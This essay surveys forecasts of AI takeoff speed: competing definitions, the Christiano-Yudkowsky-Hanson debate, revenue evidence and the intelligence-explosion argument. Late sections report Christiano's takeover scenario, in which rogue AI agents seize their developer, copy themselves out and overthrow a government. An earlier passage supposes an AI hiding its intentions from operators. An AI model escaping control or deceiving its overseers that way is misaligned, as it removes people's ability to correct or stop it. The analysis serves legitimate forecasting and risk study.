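# Forecasting the final stage before transformative AI: fast and slow takeoff models and how each is justified

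## What is being forecast, and what "fast" and "slow" mean

Takeoff is the transition of AI from one level of capability or impact to a much higher one. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which people use AI to build AI, so each better model can speed up the research that produces the next. People have disagreed for years about how fast this loop runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a well-known 2008 exchange between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson expected decades of piecemeal invention, much like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the argument for gradual takeoff in 2018.

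Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted a definition of this kind in 2016 but found that most readers underestimated the scale of change it described. To correct this, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution moved those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that modellers often define transformative AI numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. World output now grows by about 3% a year. At 30% a year,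 it would double in a little over two and a half years.

The final stage begins when AI clearly speeds up AI research and ends with transformative AI. On the gradual view, also called slow takeoff, AI visibly transforms the economy over years before the most powerful systems exist. On the abrupt view, or fast takeoff, most of the change falls in a short period at the end, with little transformation before it.

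A takeoff forecast takes the start of the final stage as given and estimates how long the stage will last and what shape it will have. A timeline forecast instead estimates when transformative AI will arrive. For example, Open Philanthropy gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Two people who expect the final stage to begin in different years, such as 2028 and 2045, may still agree that it will last eight months.

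The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts timelines and takeoff separately. It moved the median date for full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from full coding automation to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. But timelines and takeoff are partly related. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, takeoff tends to be shorter if human-level AI is easier to develop, partly because developers would still have room to raise spending quickly when takeoff begins.

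### Where the clock starts and stops

Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, takeoff is fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* extends the test to intervals of n and 4n years and applies it to estimates of past output. It finds only two apparent cases of "fast" growth, both before 3000 BC, where the records are thin.

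Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, so "slow" describes an economy growing about six times as fast as today's. The label has confused people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will take "slow" to mean "a long way off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

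Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, used a different interval in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine, without reference to world output. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use roughly the same end points but call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. They would therefore call an eight-month takeoff fast and a five-year one slow, while Bostrom would call both moderate.

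Davidson begins earlier. His interval runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Several words in that definition carry weight:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. Some of a plumber's work counts.
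- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people now doing the task. One very able system that is too expensive to copy would not qualify.

The starting point, AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since world output is around $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to labour. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and at 50% the effects might already be close to transformative. He considered using growth rates instead, say from 5% a year to 30%, but bottlenecks might hold output back while capabilities grew explosively. The drawback of his choice is that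 the share of cognitive tasks AI could do is hard to measure.

Bostrom's interval starts roughly where Davidson's ends, so a single forecaster can give quite different estimates for the two. Davidson's median for his own interval is about three years, while his best guess for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is less than one year. He concentrates on the earlier interval, from AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential to AI at human level, because he thinks there is more disagreement about it.

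The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, most of them inside AI companies. The first is the Automated Coder, which the project's 2026 timelines update defines as an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Similarly, the company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose a Superhuman AI Researcher. Next comes AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

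*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports medians of 9 to 18 months from the project's published forecasts for the time between the Automated Coder and AI at top-expert level. The 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters think a much longer wait is possible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the project's figure as 1.5 years if development proceeds at full speed.

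Some of these definitions concern what AI can do, and others concern its effects on the world. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on Davidson's framework, calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Sarma and colleagues add a stage in between. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then businesses start using it, and only after that does it affect productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

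Authors also differ on whether takeoff happens mostly before or after transformative AI arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses the word for what happens afterwards, whereas Davidson's interval is nearly over by then. A forecast that "takeoff will take two years" therefore means little without a stated start and end point.

### The measures behind the curves

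Any claim about the shape of takeoff is a claim about some curve, and five terms come up constantly in describing it.

Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers found these laws by training many models of different sizes. The loss follows a smooth curve that is close to a power law. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Such curves have held over several orders of magnitude, but they do not by themselves predict which jobs a model will be able to do.

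Developers also improve their methods. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, rises as they need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, A has doubled.

Effective compute, E, multiplies the two together:

E = A × C

where C is the compute that goes into training. If developers double A and quadruple C, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson splits C again, into the number of operations a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent, so that the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of three growth rates: software, hardware and spending. This bookkeeping treats every new idea as equivalent to having more of the old kind of compute. Davidson says openly that his framework covers improvements within the current paradigm of machine learning and leaves out the discovery of a new one.

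The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single capability score. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near the top. Epoch's method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together from whatever scores are available, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

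A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may not take two hours.

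### Speed and continuity

Speed is how quickly capability or impact rises, and continuity is whether that rise follows a trend. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise and allows all four combinations of fast or slow with continuous or discontinuous. For example, progress can be very fast and still follow a predictable curve, or slow overall but broken by unexpected jumps. People still often use "fast" and "discontinuous" as synonyms.

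A discontinuity is a jump in a stated measure well above its earlier trend. Its size is usually given in years of progress at the old rate. If a score has risen by 5 points a year and a new system raises it by 40 at once, the jump equals eight years of progress.

How sudden progress looks depends heavily on how it is measured. Researchers once reported that certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) in which many of those sharp transitions vanish when models are scored on the probability they assign to the right answer, instead of having each answer marked right or wrong. Measuring time horizons may eventually introduce a sharp transition. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the time horizon infinite. The curve would then turn vertical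 without any sudden jump in the underlying abilities.

Astral Codex Ten uses an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year to show that smooth progress can have abrupt consequences. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's IQ grows at the same exponential rate in both years. Evidence that capability will grow smoothly therefore does not settle whether its impact will be gradual or abrupt.

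### One path, several verdicts

In one hypothetical scenario, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2027 and 100% in January 2029. Superintelligence follows in January 2030. World output grows by 3 to 6% a year until January 2029, then doubles within twelve months. An index of AI capability rises smoothly throughout.

This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling begins in January 2029. Even at 6% annual growth, output would have risen by only 26% over the previous four years. For the takeoff to count as slow, an economy that grew 5% in both 2025 and 2026 would have needed to grow about 35% in both 2027 and 2028.

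Takeoff lasts two years by Davidson's definition, somewhat less than his median. If doing 100% of cognitive tasks counts as human-level, Bostrom's interval is the year 2029, which makes the takeoff moderate. A one-year interval is on the border between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "fast" and "slow" bands.

The path is continuous in capability, because the index stays on its trend, but not in output, which doubles in one year. At growth of 3 to 6% a year, that doubling would take 12 to 23 years.

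The path also assumes that companies leave most of what AI could do undone, whether because of regulation, slow reorganisation, or developers who keep their best systems to themselves. Growth never exceeds 6%, even though Davidson estimates that AI could already add about a tenth to world output at the start of 2027 and far more by the end of 2028. Anyone who thinks businesses adopt profitable tools promptly will find this hard to believe, though it will seem natural to someone who expects the decisive progress to happen inside laboratories.

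### How long the two views look alike

A slow takeoff model predicts years of unprecedented economic growth before the economy first doubles in a single year. A fast takeoff model predicts that the years before the final stage will look ordinary. Ordinary years are weaker evidence against slow takeoff than they might seem, because the period of unprecedented growth can come late.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the point with a simple economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work. Total output is therefore human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows this economy with human output fixed at 100, to isolate what AI adds.

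| Year | AI output at start | Total output at start | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years, which is just under a doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete it. This economy therefore passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. But at the start of year 1, four years before the first one-year doubling, AI accounts for only about 1% of output, and during that year it adds less to growth than the world economy's current growth without AI.

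If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the growth that AI adds is 1% one year, 11% the next and 100% the year after, and the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast is at growth of about threefold a year. To see why, suppose AI output multiplies by k each year and equals a fraction a of human output when the doubling year begins. With human output held at 1, total output goes from 1 + a to 1 + ka that year, which is a doubling if a = 1/(k − 2). Total output can have already doubled from a start with almost no AI only if a is at least about 1, so k can be no more than about 3.

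Both economies follow smooth exponentials, with no discontinuity, and differ only in the growth factor. Three years before the one-year doubling, AI adds 7% a year to output in the first economy and about 0.1% in the second, a gap that would show in good statistics. Four years before, AI adds only 2% in the first, which could easily be mistaken for a good year of ordinary growth. In the real economy the gap would be harder to detect, because AI that needs human work alongside it will add less at each step. To tell the two views apart sooner, a forecaster has to look inside the companies that build AI or find reasons to expect one growth factor rather than the other.

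## The argument for a gradual final stage

Paul Christiano set out the best-known case for a gradual final stage in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He thought that he and his opponents largely agreed about what superintelligent AI would do once it existed, but disagreed about the years before. Christiano expected that by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, strange things would already be happening and most people would have noticed. He described the abrupt view as one in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between.

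With a premise about competition that he spelled out in later discussions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be very valuable. It would bring growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better one.
3. Because such AI is obviously valuable, many well-funded developers will compete to build it, and few useful steps will go untaken for long.
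4. Therefore AI's impact will ramp up over a period of years before the most capable systems exist.

These arguments assume that developers want useful AI and trade off one quality against another, such as generality against speed. The best available combination improves a little at a time. Christiano uses the same idea to argue that we can learn little about AI from the large gap between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution did not select either species for usefulness.

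He also observed that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because it has large effects before superintelligence as well as after it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a running commentary on the essay in 2021, thought this was misleading. The claim holds only if both sides expect superintelligence to become possible at the same time. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than people who expect a fast one, so the large effects they predict may also come later.

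### Hanson's argument from many small innovations

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a different argument. He held that ability comes mostly from many small innovations and pieces of knowledge, each useful in a narrow range, and rarely from one deep insight into how minds work. These are spread across many firms, which sell them to one another, copy them and hire each other's staff, so a firm that pulls ahead also helps its rivals. To overtake the rest of the world in a few weeks, a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

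Hanson illustrated this with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at making better tools that it can outcompete whole industries. He then pointed to a real attempt by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team's inventions, including the mouse, spread around the world, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

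Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI will be messy and have many parts, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case. If someone found a simple and very general learning method, Hanson's argument would lose its main support, but Christiano's could still hold, provided that early versions of the method were useful and many firms were working on it.

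Large language models partly undercut the picture of separate tools from separate firms, since one broad training recipe produces models that can write, program and prove theorems. But the models also draw on an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge would suggest. His point about leakage has held up better. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano's complaint that improvements in AI algorithms spread easily even under normal circumstances, and that thieves could take them quickly. But leakage between a handful of AI companies would not stop them from collectively leaving everyone else behind.

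### Does a slightly worse system come first?

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, for example, its builders had a pile that was almost critical. But he objects that someone can always look back over a development and find a measure on which it was smooth. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained only a small amount of new technology, so progress looks steady if measured by technical ingredients, even though the program's playing strength broke sharply from the previous trend.

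Christiano's answer is to choose in advance a measure that people care about, such as AI revenue. Whatever developers optimise for should improve steadily, even though other features can change suddenly. His test based on world output (a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling) meets this standard. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no such four-year doubling would occur, so the two clearly disagreed about a specific prediction.

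The answer works, but it changes the premise. "Slightly worse" now has to mean slightly less useful, whereas the nuclear pile and AlphaGo's predecessors were only slightly less advanced. The revised premise already includes much of what the next premise was supposed to establish.

Usefulness could jump too. In the discussion of the 2018 essay, one reader suggested that AI researchers may be solving some crucial sub-problem with a method whose computing time grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. A better algorithm would then suddenly make large problems solvable, and if computers were already fast enough, takeoff could follow quickly. Christiano asked for examples of such improvements that had significant economic impact. He said he knew of none, and that if they were common, it would probably change his view a lot. The reader could offer only a niche result from unpublished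 work.

### Is the slightly worse system already valuable?

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the inference from technology to impact. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was not good enough to replace other methods, but the second was good enough to start replacing them. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

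At some thresholds specific to AI, a small gain in ability could completely change a system's behaviour. A system that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it did not, but one that could hide all of them might act on them at once.

Christiano replied that new technologies usually start out worse than whatever they replace. In a small field nobody pays attention to a new technology until it is ahead, but in a large field people notice early and invest heavily before it catches up. He thought this had happened with solar power, digital computers and deep learning (the kind of machine learning behind today's AI). An observer can then follow a smooth curve for each technology and see roughly where the two will cross. In 2021 he called deep learning useless for virtually all tasks, but expected it to overtake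 people and other software fairly soon on a huge range of important ones.

This is a good reason to think that forecasters will foresee the crossing, but a weaker reason to expect its effects to be gradual. If AI overtook people at every job in the same month, the economy would change abruptly even if everyone had known the date in advance.

How gradual the final stage is therefore depends largely on how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and AI becomes good enough at another 100 of them each year. The change in each task is sudden, but the number AI can do rises steadily for ten years. If 900 of the tasks instead require the same missing ability, AI can do at most 100 tasks until it gains that ability, and could then do all the rest. Christiano's premise holds only if the real economy is something like the first one.

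One ability that AI may lack across many occupations is learning on the job, as a new employee does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models still lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their productivity. He thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. Many occupations require learning on the job, so if that is the missing ability, one advance could make AI much more useful in all of them at about the same time.

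### Does competition prevent surprises?

Christiano argues that many people work towards a goal when it is obviously valuable, and that for past technologies in general, most progress was gradual on most measures where there was a lot of spending. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be an exception should give a reason. The physics of the chain reaction provided a very strong reason in the case of nuclear weapons, but he saw nothing comparable in AI.

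Yudkowsky's counterexample in 2021 was EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience. He thought that, if the result held up, it flatly contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same area. Christiano allows for surprises up to a certain size. A private team might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so its steady progress would look like a jump to outsiders. He argues that surprises like this get smaller relative to the field as it grows.

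Another critic pointed out that the argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, flight in general was fairly crowded, with balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight arguably was not. After any surprise, a defender of the gradual view can say that the winner had been working in an uncrowded field. Christiano responded by using broad goals, such as making money, and asking how much of all technological progress came from upsets. He thought the share was very small.

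The critic also suggested that a new idea may change the rate of progress without causing an immediate jump. Christiano accepted this as broadly compatible with his view of the future. The concession still matters for forecasting the final stage, because a new method that triples the rate of progress would cut the remaining time to a third without any jump in ability.

AI's output of new mathematics rose very suddenly, even though the systems responsible had plenty of slightly worse predecessors and competition was intense. AI companies had pursued mathematics for years, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on when AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that in October 2026 AI produced a surge of advances that Christiano argues surpassed those of the previous decade. Constantin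 reports that Christiano also pointed to hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

Christiano called it an extremely alarming warning shot for many people, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He noted that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but also gets far more investment. One would expect ability to turn into output faster in mathematics than in most of the economy, because a proof needs no factory or licence. Much of AI research is similar in that respect.

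### Does useful AI reach the economy?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could fail if something keeps useful AI out of the economy, as Yudkowsky expects. He says that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design is no longer the slow step. AI may be able to drive a car, but it cannot persuade officials to allow the car on the road. In 2021, his main expectation was that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds. He thinks institutions tend to hold world output to its trend until a system appears that can bypass them.

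Christiano replies in part that a lot of useful work doesn't need anyone's permission. In a discussion after the 2021 exchange, he thought it was easy to see how existing AI could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no regulatory change or further technical progress. But $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output, and his test requires output to double. His reply makes it hard to claim that regulation keeps AI out of the economy altogether, but it gives much less support to the idea that AI could raise growth to 19% a year while hospitals, building sites and governments carry on as before.

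### What the gradual view predicts, and how it has fared

Christiano put the disagreement in terms of revenue. On the gradual view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so full automation looks like a continuation of the trend. On the abrupt view, they earn less before that point, though it is unclear how much less. He suggested revenue anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion.

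Rising revenue should then gradually shift belief towards slow takeoff. Suppose someone who holds the abrupt view expects AI revenue to stall somewhere in that range until takeoff, and thinks the stall is equally likely to come in any of the six tenfold steps. Each step that revenue passes rules out a sixth of their original probability. It doesn't count against the gradual view, which predicts that revenue will pass every step.

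| Annual revenue reached | Share of the abrupt view's range already passed | Factor by which the odds shift towards slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |

Christiano conceded that, on this reasoning, no similar evidence could ever build up for fast takeoff, but he thought that was simply how it is. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment during the morning, each morning hour that passes makes Bob's view less likely.

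A critic who expected a fast takeoff rejected the prediction that Christiano had assigned to him. He said he could no more use his belief in a fast takeoff to predict how much money today's software will make than a physicist could use conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. He added that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn at least $1 billion. He thought the controversial part of the gradual forecast was the $100 trillion at the end, and that passing the early milestones gave little support for it.

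Christiano answered that believing in fast takeoff does imply something about revenue, because takeoff is slow if weaker systems transform the world first. He also denied that the early milestones had been obvious, since few people could have been sure beforehand that training a model to imitate text would let it handle customer support or write useful code. He seems to be right that the abrupt view rules out very high revenue before the end. But how much the lower figures count depends on the assumption of equal steps, and the rise in revenue so far gives no evidence either way to someone who expects it to stall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

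Revenue has risen. When Christiano made this argument, he expected general AI systems to earn about $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, and by Christiano's reckoning it shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of almost three. More than a billion people now use AI.

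World output is still growing at its usual pace, and $68 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but these figures don't resemble those of an economy on its way to doubling in four years.

Small economic effects so far do not refute the gradual view, since the period of unprecedented growth can come late. If the first one-year doubling of output is still ten years away, growth in 2026 should look ordinary.

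The growth rate of AI revenue is harder to reconcile with the gradual view than its level is. In the simple economy described earlier, takeoff is slow only if AI output grows by no more than about threefold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed to about 47%, but even that would multiply revenue by 4.7 if it continued for a year. One company's sales can grow faster than the whole industry's, partly at the expense of rivals, and growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so AI as a whole may well grow by less than threefold a year. Still, revenue can pass through the levels in Christiano's table, and so appear to favour slow takeoff, while growing quickly enough to produce a fast one.

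### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He said that much of this risk lies further out, but that there is meaningful risk in the next 6 to 12 months. Nichols reports that Christiano spoke the next evening of material risk within 6 to 18 months, and said there was no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

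In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Christiano's biggest short-term worry is that companies are automating AI research itself, which could quickly increase both the amount and the quality of research labour. He also thinks there is very little chance of the transition looking smooth. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on both points in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

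In his scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a rogue swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. None of this requires AI to have transformed farming, construction or health care first.

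Mowshowitz judges that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. This is fair with respect to the mechanism, since Christiano still describes AI gradually speeding up AI research, with visible precursors such as the surge in mathematics. In the 2021 discussions, he said he was predicting relatively continuous growth in the performance of AI systems, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

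A takeoff can start earlier without changing shape. Davidson (2026) makes a related distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He treats METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

The economic half of the gradual view is harder to defend, because an economy takes time to transform. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2029, as in the hypothetical scenario above. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would again have to grow by more than a third in both 2027 and 2028, and almost nobody expects such growth in 2027.

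A takeoff could pass Christiano's test even if superintelligence came before the four-year doubling, because the time needed to build factories and power stations could hold the economy back. Output might grow by 19% a year from 2028 to 2031, doubling over those four years, and first double within a single year in 2032. The prediction that made the gradual view interesting, that weaker AI would visibly transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, would still have failed.

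In 2021 Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. His current one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, in an economy still growing at 3%, already exceeds that 30%, without counting the chance that it arrives in 2028 or 2029 with the economy still little changed. If AI development isn't slowed, his current numbers seem to imply that an abrupt final stage is considerably more likely than he used to think, though he gives no new figure for it in the interview and lectures.

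He had described this route himself when he argued that revenue growth favours slow takeoff. He added that the most realistic case for fast takeoff was a belief that powerful AI is very near, so that weaker systems do not have time to make a large impact first. He now gives that possibility a one-third chance within a year. This route also weakens his earlier point that evidence for fast takeoff cannot build up in advance, because signs that AI is close to automating its own research, while its revenue is still a tiny share of world output, are such evidence.

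Forecasters who still expect a gradual final stage therefore tend to expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed. On his dates, the economy has more than a decade for a four-year doubling before AI can do everything, so Christiano's original argument can still apply.

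## The argument for an abrupt final stage

The oldest argument for the abrupt view comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design another that was better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

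Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) made much the same argument as his 1965 paper, but added that the explosion begins only once people have designed a machine that is "good enough". Neither paper specifies how good that is. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of design ability and build a machine that scores 110, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion.

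The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that a better designer will achieve a large enough further improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers called one version of this premise the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that if one designer is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design are more intelligent by the same amount. The argument also depends on how long each design takes. If every machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

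### The return on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) addresses the missing premise. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself, for example by finding better algorithms or obtaining more computing power. This differs from an ordinary economic speed-up. In Robin Hanson's earlier model, an economy of emulated human brains doubles in a matter of months, but nobody in it is smarter than a human.

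Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and levelled off, until the final pull raised k to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

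The level doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. In AI, building a chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while rewriting software or renting more computers is like a prompt one.

Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He uses it to separate three possibilities.

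| Return on reinvestment | Reason to expect it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 ("fizzle") | Many problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal gain | Millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1 ("combustion") | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it grows exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work |
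| k well above 1, with short delays ("explosion") | People could never reinvest their discoveries in better brains, but AI can | A system improves itself far faster than human institutions change |

Computer chess illustrates both the case for a fizzle and a weakness in it. Returns to computing power diminish, since a fixed chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. But improvement as a whole need not run out, because programmers can also improve the programs. Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running on about a quarter of the computing power of Deep Blue, the machine that beat him in 1997.

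### Feedback that passes a critical strength

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. His scenario requires that an AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, that it can do so without waiting for new factories, and that the gains continue until it is far more capable than people.

How soon gains can be reinvested can matter more than how large they are. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested each hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, while one that pays out only at the end of the year might return 100-fold. An AI would therefore prefer small, quick improvements to its own code over better chips that take years to arrive.

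He also argues that past growth is a poor guide to future growth because human brains stayed the same throughout. Astral Codex Ten quotes his challenge to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing hardware to keep improving at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Minds running a million times as fast as ours could fit all the thinking time between Socrates and Turing into about 21 hours, so he asks whether they would still take eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would take 47 seconds, though in practice something else would limit their speed.

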